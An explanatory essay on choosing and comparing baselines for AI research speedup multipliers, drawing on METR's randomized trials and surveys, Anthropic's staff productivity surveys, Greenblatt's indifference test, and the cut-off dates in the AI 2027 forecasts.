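# Choosing the baseline for an AI research speedup multiplier

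## What a research speedup multiplier is and what it is compared with

An AI research speedup multiplier measures how many times faster AI research goes because the people doing it use AI. At 2x, a laboratory does in one year the research that would otherwise take two. Forecasters use these multipliers to estimate when AI systems might take over AI research altogether. Companies also use them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a 2x threshold for AI progress in its assessment of the risks from automated research.

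The published figures differ widely, even for one company within a few months. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also describe a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on the research teams, in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain to be smaller than either number. In April, Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, quoted in Kwa (2026), put the effect of AI on the overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling. These figures can all be true because they measure different quantities and use different baselines.

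### The ratio

A speedup multiplier is a fraction:

speedup multiplier = rate of research with AI ÷ rate of research in the comparison case

The baseline is the case that the sped-up research is compared with. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define one version of the multiplier in *Takeoff Forecast*, a projection of how quickly AI might improve once it can do all of a laboratory's coding. Their multiplier is the number of weeks of work without AI that bring as much algorithmic progress as one week with it, so 5x means that five weeks without AI match one week with it. Researchers working "without AI" in this baseline may still run experiments on AI models and train on data that models generate, but they may not have post-2024 models choose or carry out the experiments.

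When the multiplier is meant to isolate AI's contribution, its denominator is an estimate. A laboratory goes through 2026 only once, with its AI tools in use, so nobody observes the same people doing that year's research without them.

The laboratory can base that estimate on its pace before AI helped, but at that time it had fewer people and chips and was working on different problems. It can also ask its staff, who have to imagine how the year would have gone without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers in this way. It warned readers about the answers because people in its early 2025 study had overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

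Or it can run an experiment that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. This is the closest anyone gets to measuring the denominator, but it is getting harder to do. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the software developers in its experiments said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiments were therefore missing tasks on which AI probably helps a great deal. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that human participants vary in skill, which makes one year's trial hard to compare with the next. A trial of separate tasks also does not directly measure how much a whole laboratory gets done in a year.

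### Four quantities that people call speedup

The narrowest speedup multiplier compares the time a task takes with and without AI. If a script took four hours to write by hand and takes one hour with AI, the speedup on that task is 4x. But coding is only part of AI research, which Chan and colleagues divide into thinking up and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes most of the coding), running them, and analysing the results. A large speedup in coding can leave the other activities taking about as long as before.

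Output per researcher covers the whole working day, and it usually gives a lower multiplier than time saved on tasks. In the METR survey, the median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed, but the same respondents' median gains in the value of their work were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how METR asked the question. METR had expected something like this. Once AI makes a task quick, people do more of it, for example by building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand and matters little to the project. METR (2026) therefore has separate terms for uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. One can also express output per researcher as serial labor acceleration, meaning how many times faster every employee would have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are now.

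The research produces algorithmic progress, which means more capability from the same computing power. This progress is usually measured by the computing power, or "compute", needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If that amount halves in a year, Chan and colleagues count a 2x improvement in efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The present pace is less certain. The estimates collected in the paper range from 1.5x a year, for the first and largest stage of training in small models, to 10x a year for all the methods together, so the top of the fraction is not firmly known either.

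Efficiency grows exponentially, and a speedup multiplier applies to the rate of that growth. If efficiency triples every year, doubling the speed of research produces two triplings in a year, so efficiency grows ninefold, not sixfold.

The broadest of the four is overall AI progress, which also counts the gains from larger training runs. It is commonly measured in effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, defines the growth in effective compute between two models as how many times the older model's compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew by a factor of 2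 × 2 = 4. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes earlier models that calculate effective compute in the same way, by multiplying software efficiency by training compute.

### From a faster worker to faster progress

Converting one of these quantities into another requires knowing what goes into AI research. The inputs are people, experiment compute (the computing power for trying out ideas) and training compute (the computing power for the final runs that produce a finished model). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

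People and experiment compute together produce algorithmic progress. The simplest formula for how they combine is one that economists have long used for labor and capital, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

rate = labor^a × compute^(1−a)

The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly labor affects the rate. Since the two exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the rate, but doubling labor alone raises it by less. If a is one half, doubling labor multiplies the rate by about 1.4, and doubling the rate takes four times the labor. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) reports that a formula of this type, with computing power in place of capital, fits five decades of AI research output reasonably well.

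Cobb-Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is exactly 1. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1, as in Kwa's example of butter and margarine, and complements if it is below 1, like left and right shoes, where more of one is of little use without more of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the more general formula, which allows other elasticities, for research compute and labor. Tasks within a working day can also behave like complements. Favaro and Clark report that as Anthropic's staff produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

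Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses the formula twice to estimate how much eight times as much code might speed up research. He first applies it to an individual researcher, with coding and all other work as the two inputs. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI does not speed up their other work, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Producing eight times as much code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times (8^0.5) as productive. He next applies the formula to the laboratory, with labor and compute as the inputs and a labor exponent of 0.55, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. With compute unchanged, 2.8 times as much labor makes research about 1.77 times as fast.

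The first of these steps depends little on the elasticity. Kwa tried values from 0.5 to 2, and the gain per researcher stayed between 2.75x and 2.91x. This is because he starts from how much code people produced. If coding and other work are strong complements, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so they can only have produced eight times the code if AI made coding more than 20 times faster. That speedup would have freed many hours for the rest of their job. The assumption about the worth of a line of code is shakier. AI may write wordier code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and Kwa's own central estimate of the gain per researcher is lower, at 2.5x. He also notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

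Redwood Research guesses that better algorithms account for about two thirds of overall AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, to 1.77 times its earlier rate, overall progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3). So the same laboratory in the same quarter could have a multiplier of 8x in code, 2.8x per researcher, 1.77x in algorithmic progress and 1.5x in overall progress. The exponents and shares are guesses, and other values would change every number after the first.

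### One laboratory, three multipliers

Choosing the baseline is separate from choosing the quantity to measure, as an invented laboratory can illustrate. One unit of progress here is one halving of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. In 2026 the laboratory makes 3.0 units of progress a year, up from 1.0 in 2024, before AI helped. With its 2026 staff and compute, it would make 1.5 units a year without AI and 2.4 with the AI tools of 2025.

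| Comparison case | Units a year | Multiplier for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory as it was in 2024 | 1.0 | 3x |
| 2026 staff and compute, no AI | 1.5 | 2x |
| 2026 staff and compute, 2025 tools | 2.4 | 1.25x |

The laboratory can correctly report a speedup of 3x, 2x or 1.25x, depending on the baseline. Only the 1.0 baseline comes from its records. The 1.5 and 2.4 baselines describe hypothetical versions of 2026, and they are exact here only because the example stipulates them.

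Between 2024 and 2026 the laboratory hired people and bought chips, which alone would have raised its pace by half, from 1.0 to 1.5. The tools of 2025 would have raised it by a further factor of 1.6, to 2.4, and the newer tools raise it by another factor of 1.25, to 3. The 3x multiplier therefore includes hiring and chips as well as AI, the 2x multiplier (1.6 × 1.25) covers the full effect of AI on the present laboratory's pace, and the 1.25x multiplier covers only the past year's improvement in the tools.

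The growth from 1.0 to 1.5 may also understate how much the extra people and chips contributed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady improvement has required more and more research effort because new ideas become harder to find. If the same is true of the laboratory, its 2026 staff face harder problems than their predecessors did, and the extra people and chips have had to make up for that before they could add any speed.

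Forecasters sometimes compare future progress with a past pace. The METR pilot study asked participants how likely it was that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much relative growth in effective compute as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration, and any cause would count, including faster growth in computing power.

Even with the baseline fixed, the multiplier depends on which quantity it measures. The laboratory's 2x speedup is measured against its present staff and compute without AI. If the exponent on labor is one half, AI must be making the laboratory's labor worth four times as much, so a manager could also report 4x for output per researcher. If algorithms account for two thirds of overall AI progress, the same 2x speedup makes overall progress about 1.7x as fast.

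Three baselines are in use: researchers with no AI, researchers with the tools of an earlier year, and the progress that would otherwise have happened. The simplest stand-in for the third is a past pace, like the laboratory's 1.0. With any of these baselines, one still has to decide which tasks to count, whether to hold computing power fixed, and which human workforce to imagine in the comparison case.

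## The case for comparing with researchers who have no AI

The main advantage of the no-AI baseline is that it doesn't change when a company releases a new model. Suppose a laboratory measures a 2x speedup in 2025 and a 4x speedup in 2026, each time against its own staff working without AI. It can divide the second figure by the first and conclude that its tools became twice as useful in a year. A multiplier that compares this year's tools with last year's does not allow that calculation. A laboratory that reports a 1.25x gain over last year's tools could be 1.3x or 10x faster than it would be without AI. Finding the total speedup would require multiplying together every yearly gain since the laboratory began using AI, which would also compound the errors in those measurements.

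The baseline also leaves out hiring and new chips. Experimenters can reproduce it on a small scale by taking AI away from some people for a few hours and timing their work, which they can't do for a baseline of the progress that would otherwise have happened.

The "no AI" baseline still needs a definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland rule out help from models made after 2024, so a researcher using a 2024 chatbot still counts as having no AI. Others set an earlier cutoff. These differences are small compared with a claimed speedup of 4x, but they matter for one of 1.2x.

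### Greenblatt's indifference test

Ryan Greenblatt stated this baseline precisely in Redwood Research's April 2026 article on Mythos Preview. In his hypothetical trade, an AI company gives up all AI assistance, and in return every employee works X times faster at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding, without burning out. The company's serial labor acceleration is the value of X at which it would be indifferent between taking this trade and keeping its AI, considering only productivity and ignoring safety. At 4x, AI is worth as much to the company as having each employee do four hours of work in every hour.

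Greenblatt lets the employees in the imagined company keep some AI, but "only 2020 AIs". This makes the question easier to answer, because many senior researchers can remember a workplace with the AI of 2020. A workplace with no AI at all is hard to picture, since search engines and translation software already relied on machine learning in 2020 and AI researchers need models to study. Allowing 2020 AIs makes the comparison only slightly less accurate, because they could do very little research work.

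The trade covers the whole job, so a tool that only speeds up coding gets credit only for what faster coding is worth to the company. For example, Greenblatt guessed that the acceleration from Mythos Preview was about 1.75x for research engineering alone and about 1.55x for all work.

It also lets the company without AI choose what to work on, so it would skip the dashboards and other extras that people make only because AI makes them quick. Those extras count in full if someone asks how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which Greenblatt calls current work acceleration. The same staff could truthfully answer 4x to that question and 1.5x to the question about the trade. Greenblatt also separates the trade from parallel labor acceleration, in which the company gets X times as many people instead of people who work X times faster. He considers the extra people much less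 useful than the extra speed for the same X.

The drawback is that nobody can carry out the trade. An experimenter can take AI away from people but cannot make them work four times as fast to see whether that compensates. An experimenter can instead measure how AI affects the time that particular tasks take.

### What METR found when it took the AI away

METR has run two randomized trials of this kind. For the first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 software developers and paid them $150 an hour. They had spent an average of five years on the open-source projects they worked on. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

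Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI assistant, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use no generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model. They could still use search engines, some of which use AI in the background, so this "no AI" condition was close to Greenblatt's allowance for the AI of 2020.

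Settling the list of tasks before the coin flip avoids a weakness of earlier field studies, several of which counted lines of code or submitted changes and found increases of 14% to 51%. AI can raise such counts without any more work getting done, for instance by splitting one change into several. Becker and colleagues instead compared times:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

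Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This is a speedup multiplier of about 0.84x (1 ÷ 1.19). The developers had expected AI to cut their times by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut them by 20%, which would be a speedup of 1.25x. Among outside experts, the economists predicted a cut of 39% and the machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

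The slowdown is a poor guide to AI research in late 2026 because the tools are old and the setting was hard for AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, many of them specific to the setting. A no-AI baseline always depends on whose speed is measured, and people who have worked on a codebase for five years are fast without AI. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, developers were 56% faster with AI, but their task was to write a very basic web server from scratch.

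The other finding has held up better. The developers did the work themselves, both with and without AI, and were still wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower. METR's warning about its later survey is based on this finding.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects took part, and they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, and the table compares them with those of the first trial.

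| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they do not establish that AI sped anyone up. METR thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

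### Why the second trial went wrong

The developers who stood to gain most from AI did not want to give it up, and some declined to join for that reason. One developer from the first trial told METR they were torn between helping with the research and enjoying the use of AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

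Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Doing all ten takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 1.9x. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial shows no speedup. The tasks that real developers withheld accounted for a smaller share of the benefit, and METR notes that the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. METR still thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

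METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing more tempting. METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the trial cannot separate the two effects because pay and expectations changed at the same time.

The timing was unreliable too. By late 2025 developers were using AI agents, which work on a task by themselves for some time. While an agent worked, its user often turned to something else, and sometimes ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how many hours to count toward each task. Some developers did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Comparing times also assumes that both conditions end in the same product, but other developers reported that the quality of their work differed, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

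Most of these problems get worse as AI improves. If AI makes developers 1.2x as fast, they lose about a sixth of a day's output by working without it. At 4x, they lose three quarters. As this loss grows, so do the pay needed to persuade people to accept the no-AI condition and the share of tasks they would rather not submit. The people with the largest gains are the first to drop out. The no-AI baseline is therefore easiest to observe when AI makes little difference, and a trial of this design will tend to understate the speedup most when the speedup is largest.

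Developers who have relied on agents for two years may also have become worse at writing code by hand, which higher pay would not fix. If so, they would work more slowly without AI today than they did in 2023, and measurements would overstate the speedup even though the definition of the baseline had not changed.

### Proposed repairs

METR listed six ways to continue measuring productivity, three of which can keep a no-AI group. METR could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could set everyone the same task so that developers can't withhold the tasks where AI helps most, though the task may then be unlike their normal work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This also reduces the selection of tasks, but it worsens the selection of people, since half of those who sign up would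 have to work entirely without AI. It also needs more participants to detect an effect of a given size, because developers differ so much.

The other three approaches don't use a controlled comparison of people. METR plans to study how developers use AI, drawing on sources that range from transcripts of their sessions to public totals such as the share of code changes on GitHub credited to Claude Code, which was about 4%. It will also keep testing what agents can do alone. Finally, it will use questionnaires, and hopes that careful wording and records of how people spend their time can make up for the known biases in the answers.

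In November 2026 METR tried out the fixed task in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. The experiment solved the problem of withheld tasks, but both groups had AI, so the 1.8x is the gain from one model to a later one. Opus 4.6 was already useful for the task, so a multiplier over no AI would presumably be larger.

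### Asking the staff instead

Chan and colleagues list ways to track the automation of AI research. They call staff surveys one of the most straightforward and expect randomized trials to take significantly more effort. A survey also covers people who would be missing from a trial because they won't give up AI. Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff about productivity.

In 2025, engineers and researchers who answered Anthropic's survey reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive (1.5x). The system card for Opus 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes an internal survey of how staff used it. A comment that the forum user wunan passed on gives the survey's result as a median of 2x and a mean above 3x for heavy users of the tools. In the Opus 4.6 system card, from early 2026, 16 employees reported gains of 30% to 700%, with a median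 of 100% (2x) and a mean of 152% (about 2.5x).

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that its technical staff had estimated their productivity with the Mythos Preview model "relative to zero AI assistance", and that the answers varied widely around a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean suits multipliers because a few very high answers pull it up less. If one person reports 2x and another 8x, the ordinary average is 5x and the geometric mean is 4x. The geometric mean of personal speedups is not the company's speedup, though, because review and experiments can still hold up the work.

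The survey results rise from 1.5x to 4x, but they can't be read as a single series. A fixed baseline makes results comparable over time only if the rest of the survey also stays fixed. Anthropic changed who answered (a broad group of staff, then heavy users) and reported medians at one time and means at another. The answers also depend heavily on how people interpret the question. In February 2026, when the typical answer for Opus 4.6 was 2x, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in a podcast interview that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%.

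METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk from automated research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the survey did little to support it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing could have influenced respondents. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". These faults mean that a difference of 1.5x between two such surveys could easily come from the method, though they don't show that the staff's estimates were too high.

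### Greenblatt against the 4x survey

Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a serial labor acceleration of 4x. He guessed 1.55x, with low confidence, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about it would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. If the true figure had been 4x, he would have expected AI research to be automated years sooner.

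His main complaint was that Anthropic had not published the question or said how long people spent answering it. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that the result fitted its own experience, but it did not make clear whether it believed the 4x figure or what it would mean by that figure. Outsiders also could not test the model themselves, because Mythos Preview was not publicly available.

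The card specified zero AI assistance as the comparison case but did not define "productivity." The word could mean serial labor acceleration, or it could mean how much longer the employee's present tasks would take without AI. Greenblatt's 1.55x is compatible with 4x in the second sense. Another estimate in the card suggests that Anthropic did not mean the first. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x, whereas Greenblatt puts the requirement at about 5x. Different models of how labor turns into progress may explain part of that eightfold gap, but it is easier to explain if Anthropic and Greenblatt are measuring different quantities.

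A second, smaller survey in the same card shows how loosely people can interpret such questions. Anthropic asked 18 employees about the model's strengths and limits. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with the respondents would have lowered these numbers, as it had with the previous model.

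Greenblatt proposed having a third party question the staff, and choosing people who understood the definitions well rather than a representative sample. That would correct misunderstandings but might not remove bias, since people who think a great deal about AI forecasting bring their own expectations. In METR's survey of technical workers, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they had its earlier findings about overconfidence in mind. They may have been better judges or may have overcorrected.

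Anthropic answered part of the complaint in its later system card for Opus 4.7, which contained an extended survey. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the survey was about Mythos, not Opus 4.7. Greenblatt welcomed the extra detail.

Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x per researcher lies between the two positions. It is based on code counts rather than the staff's impressions. His baseline was code from before 2025, when engineers already had some AI tools, so a comparison with no AI at all might give a slightly higher multiplier.

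### What later evidence adds

In the autumn, METR carried out the kind of outside check Greenblatt had asked for. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

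This result compares Anthropic with its own past, not with an Anthropic that has no AI, but it still bears on the dispute over 1.55x and 4x. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace to about 1.8x. Under Greenblatt's April formula for converting labor into progress, that would take a serial labor acceleration of about 4x, while his guess of 1.55x would have produced a pace of only about 1.2x. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

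The staff's 4x therefore looks less extravagant than it did in April, although by October they were working with better models than Mythos Preview. The calculation also depends heavily on METR's estimate of the acceleration, which, as Lorica notes, runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and drops to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. With 1.4x, the same formula gives a serial labor acceleration of about 2x.

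Anthropic's recent system cards also put their conclusions in terms of pace. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5x. In November, Anthropic again decided that it had not reached its threshold, this time for Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing METR's finding from a few days before.

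### Questions that do not name the comparison

A survey measures uplift over no AI only if respondents know that this is the comparison, and Anthropic's published wording often doesn't make the comparison clear. Anthropic's summary of its 2025 survey reports a "50% productivity boost" without stating the baseline. Someone who had used Claude for two years might have compared their productivity with a day without any AI, or with the year before. The second reading is a real possibility because the questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, has a section in which employees describe how they used AI 12 months earlier. The figures for Opus 4.6 were for uplift "from the use of" that model, which could mean the gain over no AI or over Opus 4.5.

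The two readings can give very different numbers. If the older model made someone twice as productive as they were with no AI, and the new one makes them 2.5 times as productive, the new model's uplift is 2.5x over no AI and 1.25x over the tool it replaced. If some people meant the first and others the second, the average of their answers does not estimate either.

The newest system cards still have this problem, even outside AI research. In a biology test of Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work "without Claude Mythos 5.2" would have taken 15 working days. An expert without Mythos 5.2 might have no AI or might have Opus 5.5, which came out two months earlier.

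## The case for comparing with the tools of an earlier year

A baseline can also deliberately use older AI tools, with a fixed or rolling cut-off date. With a fixed cut-off, researchers in the comparison case may use any AI released by a certain date, such as the end of 2023, and that date never changes. With a rolling cut-off, they have the previous year's tools, so the baseline for 2026 is the AI of 2025 and the baseline for 2027 is the AI of 2026.

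A multiplier with a fixed cut-off grows as the tools improve, much like a multiplier over no AI, whereas a rolling multiplier can fall while AI becomes more useful.

Experimenters have a practical reason to prefer a recent tool as the baseline. Some developers stayed out of METR's second trial because they did not want to work without AI, but going back one model is a much smaller sacrifice. A baseline fixed at one year gradually loses this advantage. In 2026, developers might object to working with 2023 tools almost as strongly as to working with none.

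### The cut-off dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own research. In the accompanying takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier with a fixed cut-off, comparing one week of work using AI with weeks "with no post-2024 AIs speeding up algorithmic progress". The definition also nearly rules out growth in training compute and assumes a projected human workforce.

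An appendix uses the term "static role" for what AI may still do in the without-AI case. This includes producing training data, serving as the subject of experiments, and distillation (training one model to imitate another), but not improving the training process. Kokotajlo and Lifland needed a rule like this because people who study AI must have AI to study. They also wanted the multiplier to cover only the kinds of work that human researchers do.

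The permitted uses of AI are the same on both sides of the comparison, so the multiplier doesn't count gains from them. For example, if a new model writes training data that makes its successor cheaper to train, the multiplier excludes that gain because the imagined laboratory without AI has the same data. If the model instead invents a better method of producing such data, the gain counts, because inventing methods is research.

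The appendix does not fit the cut-off year very well. Read literally, it rules out any AI help with writing experiment code, even from the 2024 chatbots that the defining question allows. The project's other material contains further versions of the baseline.

| Where the multiplier appears | Comparison case |
|---|---|
| Results table of the takeoff forecast | "humans-only" |
| Defining question in the same forecast | No AI from after 2024 |
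| Survey of AI researchers, late 2024 | No AI from after 2022 |
| Side panel of the scenario | No AI from after 2023 |
| Explanation in the scenario's text | "without AI usage" |

The side panel shows the multiplier for each date in the story, rising from 1.05x for December 2024 to 1.13x for April 2025 and 1.30x for December 2025. In the informal survey, four researchers at leading AI companies estimated the multiplier for their whole company, and their median answer was about 1.15x. Lifland later listed five answers, collected between November 2024 and March 2025, that ranged from just over 1.05x to 2x. The lowest came from someone who had left the leading AI companies.

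Different cut-offs could explain part of the gap between the survey's 1.15x and the panel's 1.05x. To explain all of it, the tools of 2023 would need to have made research about 10% faster than the tools of 2022 did (1.15 ÷ 1.05). Lifland did not think the 2023 tools had been particularly useful. He also thought the researchers had adjusted too little when converting faster work into faster progress, and at least two of them seemed not to have understood the difference. The panel's figures also reflected the forecasters' own judgment. Given so few answers and such a basic misunderstanding, the choice between 2022 and 2023 was probably not the largest source of error.

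### Why the forecasters chose a recent year

The mismatch came up in a 2025 online discussion of the scenario. A reader argued that the panel's 1.13x was much too low and that the true speedup was probably around 2x. Lifland cited the survey in reply, and later noticed that the survey and the panel used different baseline years. A reader then asked why the baseline was not "no AI", reasoning that if the older tools were mostly useless, this would be a cleaner comparison than asking people to remember how good those tools had been.

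Lifland answered that working without AI was harder to compare with because it was longer ago, and that people thinking about future speedups find it easiest to start from something close to the present. He added that a recent baseline was a bit more convenient for modelling.

Lifland's argument from memory is not very strong for present speedups. Greenblatt also wanted a baseline that people could remember, and he chose 2020. The respondents to METR's 2026 survey had been programming for 12 years on average and had used AI to help for only 19 months, so they had mostly worked without it. To use the tools of 2023 as a baseline, they would have to remember what those tools could do and not confuse them with newer tools from a few months later. Lifland's case is better for future speedups, because someone imagining a tool that makes research five times as fast will naturally start from their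 present working day, which already includes some AI.

The modelling argument is stronger. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading laboratory, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. One of its two methods starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people have worked on for up to eight hours. It then estimates how much more progress AI needs, measured in months at the 2024 pace. For example, Lifland's median estimates were three months to handle large codebases and six months to work without outside feedback. The simulation starts with algorithmic progress at a rate of 1 and raises the rate as AI becomes more useful for research. If overall progress averages 1.5 times the 2024 pace, those nine months of progress take six months.

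A multiplier over no AI would need a correction before it could be used in this calculation. Researchers in 2024 already had chatbots and coding assistants, so the pace of 2024 includes whatever help those tools gave. The simulation would count that help twice, once in the pace and again in the multiplier. Jurkovic guessed that the tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them. A modeller who started from no AI would have to choose a speedup factor from that wide range and divide by it. With 2024 as the baseline, the modeller doesn't need to know how much the older tools helped. However, the pace of 2024, which some company safety thresholds also use, includes the effects of that year's staff and chips as well as its tools.

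The reader in the online discussion was more concerned that people would misunderstand the panel. The reader had taken its figures to be speedups over no AI, expected most others to do the same, and worried that they would underestimate how much AI was already speeding up research. The proposed remedy was a label saying that the baseline was the AI of 2022 or 2023. Lifland was unsure about adding it to the website because it would make the panel more complicated and he doubted that many people were confused in a way that mattered.

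How much the misreading mattered depends on how useful the older tools were. If they made progress 3% faster, the panel's 1.13x was equivalent to 1.16x over no AI, and the misreading made little difference. If they made it 30% faster, the panel's figure was equivalent to 1.47x, and a reader would have thought that AI added 13% to the pace of research when it added 47%. The upper figure is too high for the panel, because Jurkovic's range includes the tools of 2024 and the panel's baseline does not. The misreading matters less for the large multipliers later in the forecast. A speedup of 5x over the tools of 2024 would be between 5.15x and 6.5x over no AI, which is enormous in either case.

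In a 2026 update to its forecasts, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario. The panel's early figures were therefore probably too high, although the first reader had argued they were too low. The complaint about the label still seems right to the extent that the older tools were useful, and adding a few words to the label would have answered it. The update describes coding uplift as the speedup "due to AI assistance" and gives no cut-off year.

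### Converting between baselines

Anyone who knows how useful both the old and the new tools are, compared with no AI, can calculate the gain from one to the other:

multiplier over the old tools = multiplier of the new tools over no AI ÷ multiplier of the old tools over no AI

In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. The median estimate was 2x for March 2026, and the forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x. These are self-reported estimates of value, not measurements of research speed, but the same arithmetic applies.

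| Date | Over no AI | Over the tools of March 2025 | Over the previous year's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.3x | 1x | – |
| March 2026 | 2x | 1.54x | 1.54x |
| March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5x | 1.92x | 1.25x |

The first two columns of multipliers rise together because each figure in the second is the corresponding figure in the first divided by 1.3. The rolling multiplier falls from 1.54x to 1.25x. It would have stayed at 1.54x if respondents had forecast about 3.1x for 2027.

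The rolling multiplier can fall even when AI adds more each year. If the 2027 forecast had been 2.8x, AI would have added 0.8 of a person's unaided output in the second year, compared with 0.7 in the first. The rolling multiplier would still have dropped, to 1.4x, because the added output would have been a smaller percentage of a larger starting total.

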